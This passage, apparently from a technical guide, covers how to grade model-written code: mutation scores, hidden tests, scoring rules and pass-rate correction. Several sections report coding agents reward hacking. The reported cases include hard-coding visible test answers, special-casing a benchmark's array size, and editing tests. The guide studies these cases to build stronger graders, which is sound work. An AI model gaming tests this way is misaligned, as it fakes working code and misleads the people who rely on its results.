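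### Suites that agents write from a specification

Coding agents do much better on expected outputs when they have a detailed specification and no faulty code to copy. For *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a written specification for each of 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete test suite. They scored each suite on an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking a single requirement. Before calculating the mutation score, they removed any test that the original application failed, so a suite couldn't raise its score by rejecting every program.

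Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score, 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 50.1%. The other four models scored below 40%. The original application passed 96% of Opus's tests and 94% of Astra's, so most of their expected outputs were right. But their tests were not thorough, even though the same two models could build most of the software. The applications they wrote from the specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests.

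The suites often lacked the right combination of inputs. One application accepts several files at once, and one of its mutants ignores every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite never passed more than one file to that command, so it couldn't catch the mutant. When Sol could also run the original application, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

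Some checks were also too weak. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong command-line program. Opus's suite requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

The Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash suites together caught 59% of the mutants, only slightly more than the 54% caught by the Opus suite alone.

These scores are low partly because Egashira and colleagues deliberately favoured mutants that few reference tests caught, and 73% of the final mutants fail exactly one reference test. They also acknowledge that the mutants need not resemble real faults. The results show that agents leave many individual requirements untested, but an agent's suite would probably catch a much larger share of ordinary wrong programs.

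Human testers leave gaps too, even with full branch coverage. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) asked 24 models to write postconditions for 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval. Each postcondition was a Python function that checks whether an output is right for a given input. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, a faulty postcondition might check only that the output is at least as large as every number in the list, so it would accept 20 for [5, 2, 10].

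People had written 603 tests for these postconditions, with inputs that covered every branch of the reference programs. Prasetya and colleagues then generated 1,662 more. They ran mutants of the reference programs to get wrong outputs that a postcondition should reject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the models, but 32 (9.6%) of its answers that had passed the manual tests failed the new ones.

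The new tests also far outnumbered the old ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the researchers chose them. The tests fully covered the reference programs, not the postconditions being graded. Measuring coverage on a reference solution has a similar limitation, because the generated function may have quite different branches.

### Which measure to trust

Low coverage can reveal gaps in a suite, but high coverage is weak evidence that the suite is good. If no test case runs part of the reference solution, the suite can't be checking the behaviour that depends on it. Unrun code in the generated function is also worth checking, because it may handle a case that the suite lacks.

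Mutants are a harder test of a suite, but the score depends heavily on how they are made. Kiele and colleagues compared three ways of making mutants for HumanEval and MBPP. One used a conventional tool that changed the code by fixed rules. In the other two, language models wrote subtle errors, either with or without seeing the benchmarks' original tests. The table gives the share of mutants that passed the original tests but failed the extended suites.

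| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Models that could not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Models that saw the tests and tried to get past them | 87.7% | 79.1% |

The same suite would therefore look strong against the first kind of mutant and nearly useless against the last. A score on mutants designed to evade a suite is weak evidence of how often ordinary mistakes would pass. But each of these mutants corresponds to a known gap in the suite, so they are a good source of new test cases.

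*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) suggests measuring how closely a mutant resembles a real bug by comparing the tests each one fails. One such measure, the Ochiai coefficient, divides the number of tests both fail by the square root of the product of the number each fails. It is 1 if they fail exactly the same tests and 0 if they share no failures. For example, a leap-year function that checks only divisibility by 4 fails on two of the eight test years chosen earlier, 1700 and 2200. A mutant that replaces 100 with 200 in the full rule fails only on 1700, so the coefficient is 1/√(1 × 2), or about 0.71.

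Hamidi and colleagues conclude that conventional mutants don't behave like the faults models produce. Liu and colleagues' reduced suites for HumanEval+ offer a more direct comparison. Test cases chosen using other models' wrong functions caught more of GPT-4's mistakes than those chosen using mutants. The evidence is weak, with only 20 mistakes from one model, but it favours real wrong solutions over mutants when a grader can get them.

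Collections of wrong solutions go out of date. HumanEval's original tests caught nearly all of StarCoder's wrong functions but only about half of GPT-4's, so a detection rate measured on StarCoder's mistakes would have greatly overstated how well the tests caught GPT-4's. TestCase-Eval's submissions have a similar problem because people wrote them, and models make different mistakes. A grader should take wrong functions from the model under test, or from a recent model of similar ability, and replace them when the model changes.

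### Trivial programs and correct solutions

The easiest way to check a suite is to run it on a program that makes no attempt at the task. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 200 existing programs and measured how many of the tests a dummy program passed. The dummy passed 18.5% on average. Some tests checked only that the program had exited without an error, or looked for a very short piece of text in its output. Others accepted either of two outcomes or ignored their own failures. After the researchers added an automatic check for such patterns and had the agents rewrite the tests it flagged, the figure fell to 3.7%. They then discarded every remaining test that the dummy passed.

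Discarding every test that a trivial program passes would be a mistake for many functions. For a leap-year function, it would leave no tests, because a program that always returns true passes every test on a leap year and one that always returns false passes the rest. When a function has few possible outputs, only the suite as a whole needs to reject each trivial program.

Running a suite on known correct solutions shows whether it wrongly rejects them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, model-written suites rejected most correct solutions, and the remedy was to discard any suite that rejected a known correct one. Only 5% to 39% of the suites passed this filter, depending on the model, and 43% of the weakest model's remaining suites were vacuous. A suite that checks nothing accepts every correct solution, so suites need to be tested on both known correct and known wrong solutions.

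*Judging Is Not Enumerating* repaired the discarded suites by keeping their inputs and replacing each wrong expected output with the reference solution's output. This increased the number of usable suites by a factor of 3.3 to 10.6, and the repaired suites still caught at least 94% of wrong solutions. The results are further evidence that these models were much better at choosing inputs than at working out the correct outputs.

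The correct solutions should also come from different sources. The surviving suites rejected 1.0% of correct solutions in the original collection, but 6.4% of those from a different family of models. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* found that acceptance by a contest site doesn't prove a solution is correct.

### A procedure for graders

A grader can combine these checks, starting with the cheapest:

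1. Run trivial programs, such as one that always returns the same value, one that returns an empty result and one that returns its input unchanged. The suite must reject each of them, unless it happens to be a correct solution.
2. Run several correct solutions from independent sources. All of them must pass. If one fails, use the task statement to decide whether the solution or the test case is wrong.
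3. Measure branch coverage on the reference solution, and add valid inputs for any branch that no test case takes.
4. Make mutants of the reference solution and examine each one that passes. Unless it is equivalent, find an input on which it fails and add that input.
5. Collect wrong functions from the model under test, using a stronger check or a person to confirm that they are wrong. Use half of them to improve the suite and the other half to measure its detection rate.
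6. Repeat the second step after every change, because each new test case may reject a correct function.

The number of functions held back in the fifth step limits what can be concluded from the result. If the suite rejects all 30 wrong functions in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate is still about 10%. That bound applies only to the kinds of wrong function that the stronger check or the person could identify.

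The fourth step finds a gap in the eight-year suite for the leap-year function. The suite rejects both constant functions and accepts the full rule, but its three leap years, 2000, 2024 and 2400, are all divisible by 8. A mutant that checks divisibility by 8 instead of 4 therefore passes all eight test cases, although it gets about half of all leap years wrong. Adding 2028, which is divisible by 4 but not by 8, catches this mutant.

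## Grading when the model can see or train on the tests

With 2028 added, the leap-year suite has nine years and rejects every wrong function described so far. But a model that sees the nine years and their answers can write a function that returns true for 2000, 2024, 2028 and 2400 and false for every other year. That function passes the suite even though it gets nearly every leap year wrong.

A pass is evidence of correctness only if a wrong function would probably have failed, but a function fitted to the tests passes whether or not it is correct. A *hidden test* is a test case that the model was not shown, either while writing the function or in feedback on it. The earlier calculations of how many passes rule out a given failure rate assume hidden tests.

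### How a function comes to fit its tests

Tests reach the model most directly through the prompt. Task statements usually include a few examples, and developers often give a coding agent their whole test suite.

Repeated feedback has a similar effect even if the model never sees the tests. Each wrong revision is another chance to pass by luck, just as when a grader tests 20 functions and keeps whichever passes.

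If tests supply the reward during training, the model learns to write whatever passes them. A model may also memorize solutions to published benchmark problems in its training data.

Fitting to the tests can happen without any attempt to cheat. Suppose a prompt shows the answers for 2023, 2024 and 2100, and the grader then tests random years from 2001 to 2400.

| Function | Visible tests | Years it gets wrong | Random hidden years needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
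|---|---|---|---|
| True only for 2024 | passes | 96 in 400 | 11 |
| Divisible by 4, except 2100 | passes | 2 in 400 | 598 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | passes | 1 in 400 | 1,197 |
| Full rule | passes | 0 | – |

The functions that hard-code 2024 and 2100 each special-case a visible test. The one that excludes every century year is a real attempt at the leap-year rule, and it passes every visible test. Hidden tests can show that all three are wrong, but a grader has to read the code to see which ones special-case a test.

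*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. It counts code as hacking only if the code passes the visible tests, fails the hidden ones, and either copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that could not work in general. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which skipped the calculation only at the benchmark's exact array size, is a similar example of special-casing.

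*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking by coding agents. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But a grader still needs hidden tests to check whether a function is correct, because an honest mistake does as much damage as reward hacking.

### Tests in the prompt

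*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) measured how much five models, all small by current standards, gain from seeing the tests. It used the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, a Python benchmark with about six test cases per task. The table shows pass@1 on the full suite.

| What the prompt contained | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Phi-4 | OpenCoder-8B | Ministral-8B | GPT-5 nano |
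|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 24% | 24% | 18% | 16% | 24% |
| About half of the tests | 41% | 43% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| All of the tests | 51% | 55% | 38% | 37% | 49% |
| All of the tests, with an order not to use them | 50% | 57% | 39% | 38% | 52% |

Telling the models not to use the tests made almost no difference to their scores, so an instruction is no substitute for hiding them.

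The gain from seeing half of the tests must come from something the models learned that carried over to unseen tests, not from memorised answers, because a function also had to pass the other half to count. When the models saw every test, none were left hidden, so the further rise of 8 to 12 points could reflect better functions, closer fitting to the tests, or both.

Much of what the models learned from the tests was probably missing from the task descriptions. One task asks for a function that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, all five models assumed that a local file would come as an ordinary path, such as /home/user/data. The tests use file URLs, which begin with file://, and models that saw the tests wrote code that handled only file URLs. Their functions passed but would fail if a user supplied an ordinary path, which the description seems to allow.

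Visible tests can also mislead a model. In another task, the function must raise an exception when a set of country data is missing. OpenCoder solved the task after seeing half the tests but failed after seeing all of them. One of the added tests contained an empty set of countries, and the model used an empty set as the default for missing data, so its function no longer raised the exception.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the code for more than 30 tasks and found that the models mostly adjusted their functions to match the behaviour the tests implied, and less often copied directly from the tests. They did not see models overfitting to weak tests, but BigCodeBench's tests are unusually precise, and the researchers expect that looser suites might lead to overfitting.

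### Repairing code until it passes

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) used 449 real bugs in Python software to study the effect of feedback. One system wrote a fix for each bug. Because bug reports rarely come with tests, another system wrote a test from the report. Both systems used the same model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The researchers then ran the benchmark's own hidden tests.

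With Claude, 229 of the first fixes passed the generated test, and 50 of those (22%) failed the hidden tests. For the other 220 bugs, the model could see the generated test and the error logs and had up to 15 rounds to revise the fix or the test. It got 22 more fixes to pass, but 14 of those (64%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 80%) failed the hidden tests.

The rise from 22% to 64% isn't all due to feedback. The 22 fixes were for bugs where the first attempt had failed, so those bugs were probably harder, and some of the generated tests may have been wrong. In four of the 22 cases, the model changed the test, and in three of those it left the fix unchanged. The loop ended with eight successes, but one had already passed the hidden tests before any revision, and two other correct fixes became wrong, so the net gain was five.

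One of the failed fixes shows how innocently this can happen. Django, a web framework, displayed the value {"foo": "bar"} with single quotes, as Python does, instead of the double quotes that the JSON data format requires. The generated test checked only that value. The revised fix converts values to JSON, without referring to the visible example, and shows the placeholder for an empty field if the conversion fails. This works for the nested values, lists and plain text in the hidden test. But the hidden test also includes a value that JSON can't represent, which should appear in Python's notation, and the fix shows the placeholder instead.

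Better visible tests help, but they don't prevent every bad fix. When Ahmed and colleagues gave Claude the benchmark's real tests, 13 (6%) of the 223 fixes that passed them broke something that had worked before. This is a minimum, because only the tests for existing behaviour were still hidden.

### Agents with two visible cases

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap. They asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each of ten tasks, the coding agent had two visible cases and could submit up to ten versions for scoring. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six held-out cases and had a language model score the results out of 100.

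Eleven of the 50 runs ended with a score of at least 90 on the visible cases, and they averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. The held-out average across all 50 runs was 11.2, so a visible score of 90 or more did not indicate a better agent. One of the eleven had hard-coded both visible cases.

Most of this gap probably has more ordinary causes. Wang and colleagues designed the held-out cases to cover requirements that the visible ones left out, and 58% of the held-out executions they could trace scored zero, nearly all because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Their five optimisation tasks are a cleaner comparison because the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. On these tasks, builders improved an existing agent by an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on held-out ones. In one run, the builder wrote instructions for the visible categories of task, selected by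 keyword, and the agent's score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases but fell 15.1 on the held-out ones.

Part of the difference between 13.1 and 1.8 is luck. The researchers kept the version with the best visible score, and in 19 of 25 runs that version beat the runner-up by at most one solved case.

Seeing a few examples can still help builders. When builders saw two test cases instead of none, the average held-out score rose from 0 to 34 on one task and from 4 to 34 on another. Increasing the number from two to four left one score unchanged and lowered the other to 15, but that drop may be noise because each condition had only three builds.

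Both studies concern tasks much larger than a single function. A function has fewer requirements for the visible tests to miss, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a generated function would fail. The models in the SWE-bench study are also old. *SpecBench* (2026), another study of long programming tasks, found that stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and held-out test results, though even the strongest had some gap. Nearly all of its models did well on the visible tests, so only the held-out tests distinguished them.

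### Two hard-coded cases in 2,000 runs

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, found almost no cheating even though the agents could read every test and run them as often as they liked, and were told in the prompt that these were the only tests that mattered. The study covered 2,000 runs, with five models each given 100 LiveCodeBench problems to solve in each of four programming languages.

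A language model looked for suspicious solutions, and the researchers checked each one it flagged. They found two cases of hard-coding, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. GPT-5.5 had worked out a nearly correct rule, but one visible test contradicted it, so it added an exception for that input, as in "divisible by 4, except 2100".

Much of the apparent conflict with the other studies comes from differences in what they counted. Wu and colleagues looked for hard-coded answers and ran no hidden tests, so their count would leave out programs with honest mistakes that the visible tests missed. Ahmed and colleagues counted every fix that failed a hidden test, whatever the reason. The Django fix would pass Wu and colleagues' check. In *AgentSWE*, only one of the eleven high-scoring runs had hard-coded its visible cases.

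The number and quality of the visible tests probably matter too. Wu and colleagues' problems had a median of 22 tests, taken from the benchmark. The SWE-bench agents had a generated test that might be wrong, and the *AgentSWE* builders had two cases. With more good tests, fewer wrong programs pass them all, and writing a correct program may be easier than special-casing each test.

The problems were also within most of the models' reach, which leaves less reason to cheat. That can't be the whole explanation, though. In 196 of the 2,000 runs, the agent never wrote a program that passed every test, and hard-coding was still almost absent. (In some of these runs the agent couldn't get its code to compile, and hard-coding wouldn't have helped.)

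Agents can cheat on LiveCodeBench problems. Gabor and colleagues used the same benchmark, in a setting where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files, and saw explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Differences in the agents, instructions or choice of problems could explain why Wu and colleagues saw so little. Two cases in 2,000 runs is good evidence that agents don't always hard-code when they can, but that rate may not hold elsewhere.

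### Weak tests as a training reward

When tests supply a training reward, errors in the tests affect every later function the model writes. GRPO, a common training method, has the model write several programs for the same problem and compares their rewards. In its standard form, each program's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

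Suppose a model writes eight programs, and the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

| Programs | Advantage with a lax suite | Advantage with a strict suite |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | +1 | +1.73 |
| Two subtly wrong | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four plainly wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

The lax suite accepts the subtly wrong programs, so training encourages them as much as the correct ones. If a suite wrongly rejects correct programs, training discourages them. If the suite rejects all eight programs, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

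He and colleagues tested the effect of test quality on Qwen3-4B, a small model. In one experiment they used rejection sampling, generating several solutions, selecting some by their test results and training the model on those. They took 4,989 problems for which the model had written at least one program that passed HardTests and one that failed. They then made three training sets with one solution per problem. The first set used passing solutions, the second used failing solutions, and the third used solutions chosen at random.

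In the other experiment, they trained the model with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, using tests from either TACO or HardTests to compute the reward. They removed LiveCodeBench problems from HardTests, then evaluated every version on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Solutions that failed HardTests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
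| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Solutions that passed HardTests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| GRPO with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training on any of the three rejection-sampling sets lowered the score for a single attempt, even when the set contained only passing solutions. The passing set lowered it the least and raised the score for ten attempts. The choice of training solutions therefore matters, but the experiment didn't compare a weak test suite with a strong one. A weak suite would accept some wrong solutions along with correct ones, so its effect might fall between those of the passing and random sets.

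The GRPO experiment compares two suites, and the better one gave better results on both measures, but the evidence is thin. On 105 problems, the gap is between two and three problems for a single attempt and eight for ten attempts. He and colleagues report one result for each suite, so a repeat could come out differently. TACO's tests also generally made more errors of both kinds, so the experiment can't show which kind caused the worse results.

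### Hidden tests and fresh inputs

The usual remedy is to show the model a few examples and grade it on other test cases. The grader can stop an agent from editing those tests by keeping them outside the agent's workspace and running them only on the finished function.

Hidden tests can reject a reasonable solution when the task statement is vague. For example, a model that can't see the tests may have to guess whether the task means a file path or a file URL. The examples should therefore make the intended meaning clear, and the hidden tests should check only what the statement and examples require.

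Hidden tests also become less reliable if a developer repeatedly uses them to choose between versions of a function. Zhang and colleagues raise a related problem with their own hidden suite for GPU kernels. It always uses the same four versions of each input, so models could come to anticipate them. The researchers suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs aimed at its weaknesses, which would make the tests stronger but cost more.

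Another remedy is to draw fresh inputs for every grading run, so the model has no fixed answers to memorise. The grader then needs a trusted reference solution or a property to check, because nobody can work out the expected outputs in advance. This remedy also fails if the model knows how the grader draws the inputs, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote the ReLU kernel. Random years quickly catch a function that has memorised 2024, but one with an exception for 2100 could pass hundreds of them unless the grader also draws century years separately.

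### Telling the model only whether it passed

A grader can also limit the feedback. Ahmed and colleagues tried hiding the generated test during revision and telling the model only whether its fix had passed. They ran one version with hints, such as the suspect line of code, and one without.

| Feedback | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: passed, then failed hidden tests | GPT-4o: passed, then failed hidden tests |
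|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 22, then 14 | 22, then 13 |
| Pass or fail, with hints | 18, then 13 | 17, then 12 |
| Pass or fail only | 14, then 8 | 16, then 11 |

Fewer fixes passed the generated test, but more than half of those that did still failed the hidden ones. The number of good fixes fell too, from 8 to 5 or 6 for Claude and from 9 to 5 for GPT-4o. Limiting feedback makes it harder for the model to copy an answer, but the loop still stops at the first fix that passes, so over many attempts a wrong fix can pass by luck. The final grade should come from tests that were not used in the loop.

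### Withholding the inputs

Zhang and colleagues went further and removed information about the test inputs from the prompt. Their hidden suite had already rejected the ReLU kernel, but to check whether other shortcuts had survived, they had two language models read the 453 kernels that had passed every test and run faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged six of these, and the researchers judged two of the six legitimate because those kernels assumed only the array size that the task specified. The models disagreed on another 42 kernels, of which one model flagged 34 and the other flagged 8.

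Three of the four remaining shortcuts are the cases described earlier: the mismatched labels, the constant in place of a calculated length, and the running product that stops at zero. The fourth is in a network that processes a sequence of 512 steps. PyTorch's version starts from random numbers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's version starts from zeros. By the last step, the starting values have so little influence that the outputs differ by no more than the tolerance.

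For these four problems, the researchers deleted the input generator and exact array sizes from the prompt and left a description of what each dimension meant. None of the kernels the models then wrote contained the earlier shortcut.

This is encouraging, but four problems are too few to show that withholding the inputs was the cause. A new attempt may avoid an old mistake by chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't report rerunning the models with the original prompt for comparison. The mismatched labels look more like an ordinary bug than a trick. Zhang and colleagues say that the model exploited its knowledge that the inputs were positive, but that wouldn't explain why it matched labels to the wrong dimension.

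The method would also be hard to apply to the whole benchmark, because someone has to describe the dimensions for each problem by hand and many fast kernels depend on knowing the exact sizes. For most ordinary functions, though, withholding the inputs has few drawbacks, because the task statement can give the input domain without revealing which inputs the grader will use.

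## Scoring and reporting the result

After running a suite, a grader must turn the list of right and wrong outputs into a grade. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) defines the two usual ways to do this. "Strict accuracy" is the share of problems on which the program passes every test case. "Test case average" gives partial credit by taking the share of test cases passed on each problem and averaging it over all the problems.

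### A function that passes on 95 of 100 inputs

Suppose a model writes a function that calculates delivery charges, and a shop tests it on 100 orders drawn at random from its records. The function is right on 95 orders and overcharges on five. It scores 0% under all-or-nothing scoring and 95% under partial credit.

The 0 means the function doesn't meet the task statement, and the 95% estimates how often it will be right on similar orders. The shop can expect the function to overcharge on about 5% of them (95% confidence interval about 2% to 11%), or about 500 orders in a month with 10,000.

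All-or-nothing scoring suits a function that will run without anyone checking its outputs, because even a low failure rate matters if the function runs often. If failures are independent, a program that calls a function with a 5% failure rate 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong output. Partial credit is more useful during development, because a version that passes on 95 of 100 inputs is probably an improvement on one that passes on 60, although all-or-nothing scoring gives both a 0.

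Graders disagree about how much credit to give a program that fails only a few tests. *IDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on software projects, describes a task on which three models passed 91.7% of the test cases in all five attempts and still scored 0. It attributes such failures mostly to output formatting and edge cases, which a person might fix quickly. Yang and colleagues report both kinds of score for their rebuilt programs but use the share of tests passed solely to compare models, because a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. The shop would have to look at the five failures to know whether they all come from one missing discount rule or from a method that is wrong throughout and happens to give the right charge on most orders.

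Partial scores also depend heavily on how the grader chose the inputs. The table compares the nine-year leap-year suite with the full 400-year cycle.

| Function | Share of the nine test years it gets right | Share of all years it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Always false | 56% | 76% |
| Divisible by 4 | 78% | 99.25% |
| Full rule | 100% | 100% |

The suite contains many century years because they expose mistakes, so the share of inputs the second function passes greatly understates how often it is right. A partial score estimates reliability only if the inputs are a random sample from the distribution that matters. The score also needs a baseline, which Zhu and colleagues include in their checklist for reporting benchmark results. On random years, a function that always returns false scores 76%, so a score of 80% is only slightly better than the baseline.

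With several tasks, the grader should compute the share of test cases passed on each task and then average those shares, as in the APPS definition. Pooling all the test cases gives more weight to tasks that have more of them. In HumanEval's original suites, four of the 164 tasks supply about a quarter of the test cases.

The two rules can rank models differently. *AixBench* (2022) compared two code generators on 175 tasks. GitHub's Copilot solved 81 tasks and aiXcoder XL solved 86, but Copilot passed a slightly larger average share of the test cases, 69.6% against 68.7%. These gaps are too small to show that either was better. *EverydayBench* (2026), which grades agents on everyday digital work, has a larger reversal. One of its 19 systems ranks seventeenth by mean score but eighth by the share of tasks passed. This can happen when a system completes some tasks fully and does badly on the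 rest.

A grader can also combine the rules. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of larger programming tasks, a solution earns a weighted score but gets 0 if it fails any "blocking" criterion. The shop could give 0 for any overcharge and partial credit for the wording of the receipt.

All-or-nothing scoring is usually the better default for single functions. The APPS paper suggested in 2021 that researchers might use strict accuracy alone once models were capable enough, and today's models are capable enough on ordinary functions.

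### Correcting the pass rate

An all-or-nothing score is only a pass rate, and the suite's errors distort it. A grader who has measured those errors can remove their average effect with simple algebra.

Let *c* be the true share of functions that are correct, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The functions that pass are the correct ones that the suite doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones that it accepts. The observed pass rate *p* is therefore

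p = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a = a + c(1 − a − r)

and solving for *c* gives

c = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

Suppose 80% of a model's functions pass a suite that accepts 30% of wrong functions and rejects 2% of correct ones. The true share correct is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.02) = 0.50 / 0.68, or about 74%. For 10,000 functions, the counts would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,206 | 147 | 7,353 |
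| Wrong | 794 | 1,853 | 2,647 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The wrong share among accepted is 794 out of 8,000, or about 10%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and the same algebra works for test suites. The adjustment is exact only when the grader knows both error rates, but in practice these are estimates.

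### When the correction misleads

The 30% might come from a sample of 30 wrong functions, nine of which passed. The 95% confidence interval for *a* would then run from about 17% to 48%, and the corrected share from 78% down to 64%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in *p* and *r*, so reporting "74%" alone would suggest far too much precision.

The correction becomes less stable as *a* + *r* approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero. With the rates above, a 2-point error in the pass rate changes the corrected rate by about 3 points. If *a* were 60% and *r* were 20%, the same error would change it by 10 points.

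The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct a model's judgements of whether recommended films and products existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the error rates came from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. A negative figure is an obvious warning, but an equally poor estimate of *a* could just as easily produce a believable one.

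A more serious problem is using error rates measured on one model to correct another model's score. If we treat HumanEval+ verdicts as correct, HumanEval's original tests accepted 7% of StarCoder's wrong functions and 51% of GPT-4's. The table shows what happens if a grader swaps those rates and assumes no false rejections.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Corrected with the other model's rate | Passed HumanEval+ |
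|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% | 76% |
| StarCoder | 34% | −35% | 29% |

The original tests overstated GPT-4's score by 12 points. Correcting that score using the rate at which StarCoder's incorrect programs pass those tests removes less than one point, while correcting StarCoder's score using GPT-4's rate gives a negative number.

It is safer to check a random sample of each model's functions by hand, including some that failed. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that PPI++, a method that uses such a sample, performed better in simulations than the Rogan–Gladen formula. PPI++ starts with the share of the sample that is correct, then adjusts for any difference between the sample's pass rate and the full set's. Suppose 72% of the sample is correct and 78% passes the suite, while 80% of all the functions pass. The sample seems slightly worse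 than the full set, so PPI++ raises the 72% by a fraction of the 2-point difference, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

The share of accepted functions that are wrong also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model attempts an easy task and a hard one. On the easy task, 90% of its functions are correct and the rest fail. On the hard task, 1% are correct, 3% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. With one attempt at each task, about 3% of accepted functions will be wrong on average. If the model instead retries each task until a function passes, each task contributes one accepted function. The one for the hard task has a 75% chance of being wrong, so the average share of accepted functions that are wrong rises to 37.5%.

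This helps explain a result that seems to conflict with the earlier HumanEval figures, in which the wrong share was similar for weak and strong models. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models' accepted functions were wrong more often on both HumanEval and MBPP. They considered what would happen if each model kept trying until it passed, so hard tasks counted as much as easy ones. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts would have left accepted functions less reliable than a single, untested function from GPT-4o. (They call the wrong share a "false positive rate".)

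### How two models swap places

Suppose two models each write 100 leap-year functions, and the first suite contains only 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Correct functions | Wrong functions | Pass on 2023 and 2024 | Pass after adding 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 that always return true | 70 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 40 that check only divisibility by 4 | 100 | 60 |

Model B leads by 30 points on the first suite and trails by 10 on the second. The first suite happens to catch model A's mistake and miss model B's. Applying the same *a* and *r* to both models widens the gap without correcting the ranking, because the model with the higher pass rate still gets the higher corrected score.

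Fiedler compared two small models on biology exam questions, with another model as the grader. One grader was barely better than chance at telling the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, but considerably better with the second's. Correcting both scores with shared error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Such a correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so the raw scores must already have been in the wrong order, and the correction widened the gap.

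Stronger tests can also change the rankings of real coding systems, as they did when Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of SWE-bench tasks that experts had screened for fairness. It re-graded the top 30 agents and rejected about 20% of the fixes that had passed. The leading agent lost 83 tasks, falling from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The runner-up lost 60 tasks, falling from 77.4% to 65.4%, and moved into first.

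Which agent ranks first depends on which tests a researcher adds. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had already found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. When *SWE-ABS* applied the tests *UTBoost* added to the same agents, the leader lost only one point and the top two kept their places.

Some of the new rejections are also debatable. One of the *SWE-ABS* tests supplies a non-text database password, such as a whole number, and 25 fixes fail because they don't convert it. Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention such passwords. This failure makes the 25 fixes wrong only if the input domain includes non-text passwords.

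### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and found many tests that rejected correct solutions. Both benchmarks ask for changes to whole software repositories, so their rates of faulty tests don't apply to single functions, but tests for small functions can have the same kinds of faults.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be other faulty tasks among those nobody audited.

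| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example | Leap-year equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: the tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a helper called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions | The tests call a helper named `is_century` |
| Too wide: the tests check behaviour the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original change fixed three problems, but the task describes one | The tests also require the number of days in February |
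| Other | 5.1% | | |

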